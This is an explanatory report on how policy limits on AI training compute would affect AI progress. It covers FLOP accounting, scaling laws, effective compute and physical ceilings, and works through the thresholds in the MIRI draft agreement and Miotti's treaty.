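# Policy limits on AI compute: how to reason about their effect on AI outcomes

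## What compute limits are and why they matter for AI outcomes

Compute, short for computing power, is the arithmetic that chips carry out to build and run AI systems. Over the past fifteen years, developers have made AI more capable largely by using more of it. A compute limit is a rule that keeps a developer from using as much compute as it otherwise could, or that slows it in turning compute into stronger models. Governments can impose a limit by law or treaty, and a company can impose one on itself. Depending on its terms, a limit may change how fast AI advances, how far it gets by a given date, which company or country leads, and what happens once the limit ends. It may also change nothing, so a large part of judging a proposed limit is working out whether it would have any effect.

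### What compute is and where it goes

The unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip performs them. The H100, a chip that Nvidia released in 2022, manages at most about 10^15 FLOP/s, and analysts describe mixed stocks of hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing rate. A training run of 10^27 FLOP would keep about 390,000 H100s busy for 100 days if they averaged 30% of their top speed, which is a fairly normal figure, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing rate of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks what goes into AI development.)

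Developers use compute in three ways. Training compute produces one model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text and other data, and in post-training, which follows, it attempts tasks and gets feedback. Experimental compute goes to research runs that test ideas. Inference compute runs the finished model for customers or the developer's own staff.

Final training runs use only a small part of an AI developer's compute. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D, meaning experiments plus training). *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts final runs at 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. For Z.ai and MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when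 they went public, the figures were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Final runs' share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

All three uses draw on the same chips, so compute that a lab uses for one is unavailable for the others. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between two rival countries, explicitly includes this constraint. A rule that reduces one use therefore frees chips for the other two, unless it covers them too.

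### Why more compute has gone with more capable models

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and the models have improved throughout. Researchers have also measured the relationship directly and found that a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly, along a power law, as developers increase compute, data and model size together. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) review these scaling laws in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They caution that although the laws predict training error well, they are less reliable for individual tasks, where performance can jump suddenly.

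The historical trend alone doesn't prove much, because newer models had better methods as well as more compute. Separating the two effects requires models that differ in compute and little else. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used two such families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes built with nearly the same methods. They measured capability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that an AI completes at a stated success rate (here 50%). On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training compute in a nearly straight line, and a single slope for both families explained about 91% of the variation within them. The line flattened a little at the top. Much of that may be because the largest models had too little data for their size, since correcting for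 this raised the share of variation explained to 95%. Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores and used only two families, so they call the result consistent with their theory but not decisive.

Better models don't always take more compute to train. OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, so its improvements must have come from something other than a larger training run. Compute is the most regular of several inputs to AI progress.

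### The lower of two limits

No developer has unlimited compute, even where no policy exists. Chips, electricity, data, communication delays and money allow only so much by a given date, and that amount is the physical ceiling. (It sits far below the ultimate limits of physics: Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* finds room for chip technology to improve by a factor of about a million.) A policy adds a second limit. The developer can use only the smaller amount:

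compute available = the lower of (physical ceiling, policy limit)

A developer's compute is limited both by policy and by how much it can assemble, and the lower of these is the binding limit. A policy changes how much compute a developer uses only when the policy is the binding limit, and only by the difference between the two. For example, a ban on training runs above 10^30 FLOP would have no effect on a company that could not assemble more than 10^28.

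The effect of a cap has to be worked out separately for each developer. At $2 per chip-hour and the same 30% efficiency as before, a run of 10^27 FLOP costs about $1.9 billion. By Denain and Wu's figures, MiniMax spent $141 million on all its R&D compute in the year to September 2025. A cap at 10^27 FLOP could hold back OpenAI without affecting MiniMax, which, at that level of spending, could not afford a run large enough to reach the cap.

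The ceiling has been rising quickly, so a limit that has no effect in its first year may constrain developers severely in its third. If a limit restricts what developers do with chips but not how many they buy, their stock of chips keeps growing while the limit is in force. In Gan's model, installed compute doubles every six months whether or not the labs pause, so a lab that pauses has more compute when it reaches each later level of capability than it would have had without the pause.

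### Effective compute

So far this is only a count of operations. The same number of operations buys more capability every year, because researchers find better ways to use them. The standard way to combine the two is effective compute:

effective compute = C × A

Here C is physical compute and A is the gain from better algorithms since some base date, when A equals 1. If a new method reaches the old result with half the compute, A is 2, and a run of 10^27 FLOP achieves what took 2 × 10^27 FLOP before. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives essentially this definition, and notes that "algorithms" is a loose term because much of the gain may come from better training data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) treats the gain both as less compute for the same capability and as more capability for the same compute.

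A cap on training runs holds C fixed while A keeps growing, perhaps more slowly than before. The cap therefore slows AI progress but doesn't stop it, and the size of the slowdown depends on how much of the growth in the product of C and A came from each.

Nobody knows the growth rate of A very well. Whitfill and colleagues estimate about 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold, and says the guess might change from day to day.

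The two factors are also probably not independent, because some algorithmic improvements help mainly at large scale. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI describes, replacing an older network design (the LSTM) with the transformer, which today's language models use, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers the extreme version, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to exploit them, and capability eventually stalls if compute stops growing. I think most people working on the question would agree that the formula is still the right place to start, but if the extreme version is even partly true, multiplying C by A overstates how much progress continues under a cap.

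### Caps, thresholds and pacing rules

A compute cap forbids using more than a stated amount of compute, for example in a single training run. A reporting threshold requires a developer that uses more than a stated amount to notify an authority or test its model, but does not forbid going above it. A pacing rule slows development without a fixed cap, for example through a waiting period or a requirement to reserve a minimum share of compute for outside customers.

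Authors use these terms differently. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes an international agreement that prohibits training above a "threshold", which this report calls a cap. The best-known number in the field, 10^26 operations, was a reporting threshold in an American executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order did not prohibit training above that number. A company can also limit its own pace. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

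Only the cap can be compared directly with the physical ceiling. A reporting threshold leaves available compute unchanged, though a developer might stay under it to avoid the paperwork. Pacing rules mostly affect timing, or how a developer divides its compute among the three uses.

### Why policy looks to compute

A government that wants to slow or steer AI could in principle act on any of its inputs: data, algorithms, researchers or compute. Sastry and colleagues (2024) made the fullest case for choosing compute, based on four properties of compute.

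Compute is detectable because a large training run needs many thousands of chips in buildings that draw conspicuous amounts of power. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can disconnect everyone else, and two people can't use the same capacity at once, as they could an algorithm. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, whereas nobody has a good measure of research talent. Its supply chain also remains concentrated in late 2026. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, that three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory the chips need, and that a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the most advanced lithography machines.

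Algorithms have none of these properties. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

Another reason to act on training in particular is that inspectors would have to watch far more places once a dangerous model exists. Barnett points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of only a few can then run it.

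Compute seems less excludable in practice than in theory. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, despite American export controls, and the middle estimate would be about a third of the country's total. Some dangerous capabilities may also not need much compute. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicted protein structures better than any human could and took less than 10^23 FLOP to train. According to Barnett, compute limits work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters to train and whatever people can train below the limit is safe. Algorithmic progress makes both conditions harder to meet.

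Heim and colleagues reply that falling costs matter less if the concern is the most capable model at any given time. As long as scaling up keeps producing more capable models, a few developers with enormous clusters will build that model, and a government can find them. This seems right for the frontier, but it offers little reassurance if the concern is a fixed level of capability, which gets cheaper for everyone to reach.

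### A running example

The calculations need numbers, and a single invented case can carry them from step to step. It is not a forecast. Its assumptions are these:

- At date 0 the largest training run uses 10^27 FLOP.
- Without a policy, the largest run grows fourfold a year until it reaches a physical ceiling of 2 × 10^29 FLOP.
- Algorithmic progress is 3.5-fold a year.
- A milestone, some unspecified level of capability, needs 10^30 FLOP with date-0 algorithms.
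- The policy caps every training run at 10^27 FLOP from date 0.

The values are invented but plausible. The starting run is about twice the size of the largest known one, xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Fourfold growth is at the bottom of the four- to sixfold range that Epoch AI gives for recent years. The rate of 3.5 is the estimate from Whitfill and colleagues. It is on the low side of the published range, which makes the cap appear to last longer than it would at a faster rate.

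After one year without the policy, the largest run is 4 × 10^27 FLOP and A is 3.5, so effective compute is 1.4 × 10^28. Under the cap it is 3.5 × 10^27, a quarter as much. This comparison assumes that the cap doesn't affect algorithmic progress, which is probably false.

The milestone lies above the physical ceiling, so hardware alone can never reach it, even with no policy. A has to reach at least 5 without the cap and 1,000 with it.

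To turn such figures into an estimate for a real policy, an analyst starts with the physical ceiling and the exact terms of the limit, then works out when the limit binds and how much it slows research. The analyst next accounts for the months that pacing rules add, the compute that a training cap leaves free, the developers outside the limit, and the end of the limit, and finally combines all of these into a range of outcomes.

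## Estimating how much compute there would be without a policy limit

The baseline for judging a compute limit is the amount of compute developers would use each year without the limit. It combines a growth path, which is how fast developers are likely to enlarge their training runs given their plans and money, with the physical ceiling on compute. The baseline follows the growth path until it reaches the ceiling, and then follows the ceiling.

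A 2024 study by Epoch AI is probably the most thorough public estimate of the ceiling. It estimated that a training run could be as large as about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, or ten thousand times as much compute as GPT-4 took. Some of the inputs are out of date, but its method of converting each constraint into FLOP and finding the lowest still works.

### Turning hardware into FLOP

Hardware forecasts come in gigawatts or numbers of chips, while limits on training come in FLOP. For a site with a known power supply, the conversion is:

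training compute = (site power ÷ power per chip) × FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds of training

A 1 gigawatt (GW) site that needs 1.4 kilowatts (kW) per H100-equivalent, including cooling and networking, can run about 714,000 of them. If each has a top speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and a utilization of 40%, meaning it averages 40% of that speed, together they perform 2.9 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), that adds up to about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

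The 1.4 kW figure is reasonable. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, or 1.26 kW per chip. The 2024 study used 1.7 kW because it counted peak demand. Using that figure here would lower the result to 2.0 × 10^27.

Nvidia's GB200, which is newer than the H100, runs at about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and a rack of 72 draws about 140 kW, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026). That is 1.9 kW per chip. Cooling and other overheads multiply this by 1.2 in a data center built for AI and by up to 1.5 elsewhere. One gigawatt therefore supplies between 340,000 and 430,000 chips, and 100 days of training yield 3.0 to 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP, only 20% to 50% more than H100s would yield with the same electricity.

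The number format matters more than the choice of chip. The rates above are for 16-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits, an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so every result doubles if the developer trains at 8 bits with the same utilization. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed. This hardly changes the count, since most chips speed up by about the same factor at 8 bits, but multiplying the count by a FLOP/s rate for the wrong format can easily make the result wrong by a factor of two. The calculations here use the 16-bit rate unless otherwise noted.

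Applying today's numbers to 2030 would be a much bigger mistake. With H100s, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 80 GW for 100 days, but Epoch AI's scaling study estimates that a 2030 run of that size would need about 6 GW. The study starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s, using 27 MW for 72 days. The 2030 run is 5,000 times larger, but the study assumes that chips will be four times as efficient by then, that 8-bit training will double the output again, and that runs will last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so power has to grow only about 200-fold.

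Epoch AI estimates that chip efficiency is still doubling about every 2.7 years, which is close to what the study assumed. The other two gains, from lower-precision number formats and longer training runs, can't be repeated. Major labs already use 8-bit formats widely, and there is little room to go lower. Training runs stop being worth extending at about nine months, because a developer that waited could start later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI expects the largest runs to reach that length around 2027.

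### Four physical constraints

Epoch AI's scaling study gives these ranges for 2030:

| Constraint | Expected by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across linked US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents available for training | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
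| Latency | 290 to 440 microseconds per layer | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

For power, the study started from about 40 GW of data-center capacity in the United States and assumed growth of 15% a year, to 90 GW in 2030. Ordinary computing would use 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. The company with the most AI capacity might hold a third of it and put 80% of its share into one run, which gives about 8 GW. That run would have to span several sites, each working on part of a batch of data and exchanging updates after every batch. The distance between sites matters little, because an exchange takes about 0.11 seconds even on a fiber loop of 11,000 km, and 240 million exchanges would fit in 300 days.

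Chip production depended mainly on making high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and on advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. The study projected that output would grow between 30% and 100% a year. Its central estimate was 100 million H100-equivalents for training, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP.

The data constraint follows from a rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling. A model trains most efficiently on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. With D tokens, the model should have D/20 parameters, so:

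training compute = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens, enough to support 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP of training compute. The compute that data can support grows with the square of the amount of data, so ten times the data supports a hundred times the compute. This is one reason the range in the table is so wide. The range also depends on how much images and video can add to text. The study left out synthetic data, which is text that models generate for training other models. It suggested that such data might remove the constraint but roughly double the compute needed per model, though nobody had shown this for a frontier pretraining run.

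Latency, the least familiar constraint, sets a minimum time for a training run. A model processes data in batches, and each batch has to pass through the layers in order, forward and then back, before the next can start. More chips can't shorten this sequence. Developers can enlarge the batches, but beyond a certain size the model learns very little from the extra data in each one. If the batch size stays fixed and the number of layers grows as the cube root of the number of parameters, the minimum training time rises as the 4/3 power of model size, while compute rises as the square. The compute of the largest possible run therefore grows as the 3/2 power of the time allowed, and halving the delay per layer would raise it 2.8-fold. Latency only becomes a limit far above the scale at which power and chips run out.

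In the study's ranking, power is the tightest constraint, followed by chips. Data could still be tighter than both, since the low end of its range is below 2 × 10^29.

### What has changed since 2024

Companies have added power much faster than the study projected. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that the world's AI data centers had about 30 GW of power at the start of 2026. The study had projected that the United States alone would reach 30 GW, but not until 2030. The United States held about 75% of the computing power in Epoch AI's 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers, so it probably already had more than 20 GW at the start of 2026. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

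Chips now look like the tighter constraint. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic wafers, the silicon discs that carry the processors. TSMC had announced plans to expand its packaging capacity by 60% a year, but capacity grew faster than that, from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025.

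Memory has been harder to supply. Epoch AI reports that in December 2025 an executive at Micron, one of the three main producers, called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" of his 25 years in the industry. The same companies supply memory for phones, cars and game consoles, and prices rose in those industries too. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI, but output has kept growing. Shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. For the baseline, the shortage is only a reason to doubt that growth will speed up.

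Wafer supply may be the next limit on chip production. The study judged that it wouldn't be a limit by 2030, but at recent growth rates it could become one around that time. Computing power sold is growing about 2.5-fold a year and new chips get about 44% faster each year, so the number of chips has to grow by about 70% a year. If total wafer supply grows by 5% to 20% a year, AI chips would go from using 12% of it to using all of it in four to six years. Europe 2031 reaches a similar conclusion by counting the lithography machines that print circuits on wafers. It expects growth in the world's AI capacity, measured in gigawatts, to slow from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, when the total would be around 370 GW.

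### Stocks and largest runs in late 2026

More recent models have probably used more training compute than Grok 4, which had the largest training run that Epoch AI lists. Infobae reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 chips for 90 to 120 days. If those were GB200s at 40% utilization, the run used between 8 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, or twice that if it used 8-bit precision. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, expects the next model to use 400,000 chips.

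The world's stock of AI chips is far bigger than any one training run requires. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and between 12 and 16 million were running, because new chips take a quarter or two to install. These estimates imply that about 12 million had been sold by mid-2025. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian trade report on Epoch AI's data, says the total grew 2.6-fold from then to mid-2026, which would bring it to about 31 million. If growth has held at that rate since, the total will be near 50 million at the end of 2026, with 30 to 40 million running.

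Those chips belong to many companies with many uses for them. At the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million, by Epoch AI's central estimates. Most of the rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and other AI work. A developer's own ceiling therefore depends on how much of this it can rent or buy. (For Chinese developers, American export controls lower it further.)

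For now, the largest runs can grow faster than the stock of AI chips by using a bigger share of it. In mid-2025, a run the size of Grok 4 used about 1% of the compute that all the chips sold by then could have supplied in 100 days. The largest runs have been growing fivefold a year and the stock 2.6-fold, so that share nearly doubles each year. The scaling study estimated that a single run could use at most about 26% of the stock. At these rates, the largest run would reach that share shortly before mid-2030, at roughly 10^30 FLOP, and could then grow no faster than the stock. This estimate is close to the one the study derived from chip production, although its inputs are two years newer. It is probably somewhat high, since it assumes that chip production doesn't slow down and that developers can link a quarter of the world's AI chips into one run.

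### Money and lead times

Chips and power could go unused because nobody will pay for them. Spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. According to a June 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was about to exceed the cash their operations bring in. Epoch AI calculates that if Anthropic and OpenAI quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their combined share could rise from 20% to about 80% within five years. For the two companies to keep quadrupling after that, the whole industry would have to more than double its spending every year, which seems feasible only if AI is already making the economy grow much faster.

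Larger projects also take longer. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI estimated lead times, the time from planning a project to deploying the resulting model. A developer can rent $30 million worth of chips almost at once. Buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. A $3 billion data center takes one to two years, and the largest data centers and their power plants take two to three years. At around $300 billion, the chip industry needs new factories, which take four or five years. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year.

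The delay matters because investors are unlikely to fund a thousandfold increase all at once. They are more likely to fund one step, see what it earns, and then decide on the next, so when one project takes longer, the later ones are delayed too. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have reached a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030 without the longer lead times, and with them it would do so around 2035.

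So far the slowdown hasn't appeared where the essay predicted it. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, to about $50 billion. The essay expected Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it to hold 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. The essay did allow that the effect might be half as large as estimated, and it noted that xAI had built its first Colossus data center in 122 days. Its argument also applies to a lab's total compute, not to its training runs, which can keep growing for a year or two if the lab gives them a larger share. The mechanism still seems to me to work in the predicted direction, but a baseline that relied on the 2035 date would probably be too low.

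### How far away the limits of physics are

Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules (Landauer's bound). A site running H100s at 1.4 kW each uses about 1.4 × 10^-12 joules per FLOP, or 500 million times as much. But one FLOP erases more than one bit. If a 16-bit multiplication erases between 16 and 1,000 bits, the site uses between 5 × 10^5 and 3 × 10^7 times the minimum energy.

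Today's CMOS chip technology would stop improving before it reached Landauer's bound, because its transistors need voltages well above the thermal noise to switch reliably and because charging the wires between them takes energy. But both limits are far off. The ceiling of 2 × 10^29 already assumes an eightfold gain in FLOP per joule from better chips and 8-bit arithmetic, and hardware at Landauer's bound could do roughly five to seven orders of magnitude more computation with the same electricity. If FLOP per joule doubles every 2.7 years, chips would take over 40 years to reach the bound, so an analyst working on the next decade can ignore it.

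### The baseline in the running example

In the running example, the largest run grows fourfold a year from 10^27 FLOP, which takes it to 1.6 × 10^28 after two years and 6.4 × 10^28 after three. The time to the ceiling of 2 × 10^29 is:

log(2 × 10^29 ÷ 10^27) ÷ log(4) = log(200) ÷ log(4) ≈ 3.8 years

From then on, the baseline is flat. In reality, the ceiling would keep rising as companies built more power plants and chip factories, but holding it fixed simplifies the later arithmetic.

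A ceiling ten times higher or lower would be reached only about 1.7 years later or sooner. The growth rate matters about as much. If the compute used in the largest run grew 2.6-fold a year, as the world's stock of chips does, it would take 5.5 years to reach the ceiling. Since the ceiling is uncertain by at least a factor of ten and the growth rate is also uncertain, it makes sense to repeat the calculation with two or three baselines and check whether the conclusion about a policy holds for all of them.

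### Usual errors

Several inputs limit how much AI compute can be produced, and a common mistake is to consider only one. AI chips used only 12% of advanced wafers in 2025, but production could not have risen eightfold at once, as that share alone might suggest, because there wasn't enough memory or packaging capacity. Similarly, more memory would raise output only until power or wafers became the limit, yet some people expect AI to slow until the memory shortage ends, or to surge when it does.

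A subtler mistake is to make a central estimate for each constraint and use the lowest. When several constraints are uncertain, there is a fair chance that one of the others turns out tighter than expected, so the likely ceiling is below the lowest central estimate. A better method is to draw a value for each constraint from its range, take the minimum, and repeat this many times. The draws need some correlation, because a company that invests heavily in chips will usually invest in power too.

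People also mistake trends for ceilings. Epoch AI's ceiling of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is almost exactly where fourfold yearly growth from 2024 would lead by 2030, so it is easy to read the ceiling as an extrapolation, or the trend as a law. Part of the ceiling was in fact based on a trend. Epoch AI took its power estimate from what utilities and analysts expected companies to build, which it said was arguably conservative as a measure of what they could build. Two years later, the buildout had exceeded that estimate.

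Extrapolation can also overestimate compute. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, projected 435 GW of AI compute by 2030. Europe 2031, which starts from that forecast, now projects about 370 GW by 2031, because a growth rate measured while AI chips were a small part of the semiconductor industry can't continue once they make up most of it.

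## Stating exactly what the policy limits

The effect of a "compute cap" depends on its exact wording, because people use the name for very different rules. Suppose one rule forbids any training run above 10^27 FLOP, and another forbids a company from using more than 10^27 FLOP a year on experiments and training together. If OpenAI used all the chips it had at the end of 2025, about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, only for training at 30% utilization, it could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP every 23 days, or about sixteen a year. The first rule would allow all of these runs, while the second would allow only one a year and leave no compute for experiments.

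### What a rule can limit

Most proposals limit the FLOP in a single training run. The most detailed is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also limits chip production and chips at unmonitored sites. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would add a limit on how fast a finished AI system can run. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limiting a measured result instead.

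| What the rule limits | Example | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP in one training run | Scher and colleagues' ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP | The same FLOP buy more capability every year |
| Chips at one site | Their limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites | Clusters of under 100 chips are hard to find |
| A developer's total research compute | A yearly FLOP budget for experiments and training | Research and customer service run on the same chips, and an inspector has to tell them apart |
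| Chip production | A ceiling on the yearly output of AI chips | Chips already sold keep working |
| Inference rate | The rate limit in Keep the Future Human | Inspectors have to watch systems for as long as they run |
| Time before a model is used | A fixed wait between training and use | The model is just as capable after the wait |
| Measured capability | The perplexity limits that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed | Nobody knows the result for certain before training |

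A limit on chip production differs from the rest in that it lowers the physical ceiling itself, though slowly.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues imagine a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP and have a technical body carry out inspections. This limit is a thousandth of the cap in the running example, and a run at the limit would cost about a million dollars. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the 10^24 limit, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

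The number is so low mostly because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* compares this to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance. The institute would rather limit capabilities directly, but developers can't measure those until a model exists, and by then it may be too late. It chose a level at which it didn't expect models trained with 2025 algorithms to be dangerous, and it calls even that a gamble.

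MIRI also wanted a margin for better algorithms. It expected the agreement to take effect one to two years after writing it, and it cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. On those figures, a run of 10^24 FLOP on the agreement's first day would match a run of 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP using 2025 methods. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B used about that much, at 4 and 5 × 10^24, so the limit is less strict than it looks. MIRI adds that recent progress seems much faster than threefold. If a government adopted the same limit today, a year of algorithmic progress would already have used up part of the margin.

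Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need permission. The developer would hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. The run could use only methods on an approved list. Scher and colleagues set the lower limit at 10^22 FLOP because models of that size have seemed harmless so far, and because sixteen H100s need about a week to reach it, so hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident. Monitoring this range would also show inspectors whether algorithms were still improving.

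Small changes in the approval procedure can change what the policy limits. An earlier wording, *Article IV* from If Anyone Builds It, treated a run as approved if 30 days passed without a response from the international agency, unless the agency gave notice that it needed longer. Under the later text, either country can block a run by doing nothing, so the lower threshold could become the cap in practice.

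The agreement would set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training for models that already exist. Developers have released the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) of many of these models, so governments could not stop people from using them. But governments might still stop people from greatly improving them. The limit would constrain post-training in practice. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Union, cites an estimate that about 20% of DeepSeek-R1's compute went into post-training. With total compute of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, that is about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times what the agreement would allow.

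The last limit is 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Any larger group would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, work together, or are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second. A separate memory limit is meant to make it harder to train one model across many small sites. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because very few individuals own that many chips and because a run of 10^24 FLOP on so few would take years. They think inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. MIRI concedes that a limit of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably.

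None of these numbers would be permanent. In an emergency, the technical body's director could change the thresholds immediately for thirty days, but keeping the change longer would require the agreement of both the United States and China. The body could also exempt work such as self-driving cars and medical technology. The agreement would also ban research into better training methods, because a fixed FLOP limit gets weaker every year that such research continues. An analysis that includes only the 10^24 limit therefore describes a much weaker policy than the one Scher and colleagues propose.

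### Miotti's earlier treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early version of this proposal. As revised in September 2025, it sets an initial "moratorium threshold" of 10^24 FLOP and an initial "danger threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, above which developers must show that they follow safety regulations. Countries would review the thresholds at least once a year and expect to lower them as algorithms improve.

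Miotti's main threshold is the same as MIRI's, but he would ban deploying, possessing and using AI systems above it, as well as developing them. Read literally, this would force people to switch off the 50 to 100 models that were already above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. The MIRI draft would let everyone keep using them. This is probably the largest economic difference between the two proposals, and a reader who compared only their main thresholds would miss it.

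Miotti's treaty also sets no specific limit on chips at one site. It requires countries to report large concentrations of advanced hardware and to negotiate inspection details later. Much of what the MIRI draft adds is an attempt to specify how to enforce the numerical limit.

### How long sixteen chips take

The site limit is a rate and the training limit is an amount. Rearranging the earlier conversion from hardware to FLOP gives the time that connects them:

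time = FLOP ÷ (chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilization)

The site's 16 H100s, at 10^15 FLOP/s each and 50% utilization, perform 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s. They reach 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks and 10^24 in about four years. Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days and two years for the same chips at the same utilization.

Both answers are correct. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the H100's speed. Utilization matters about as much. At 16 bits and 30% utilization, the site would need 24 days to reach 10^22 and more than six and a half years to reach 10^24. These two assumptions, which a summary of the policy could easily leave out, can change the time to reach the same threshold on the same hardware by more than a factor of three.

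The faster figures show a gap in the draft. At 8 bits and 50% utilization, an unmonitored site would pass the 10^23 limit on post-training in 73 days. In nine months, about the longest a run is worth continuing, it would reach nearly 4 × 10^23. The site limit therefore helps enforce the ban at 10^24 fairly well but does little to enforce the limit on post-training. Scher and colleagues suggest that the site limit might have to fall to 8 chips, but that would only extend the 73 days to 146.

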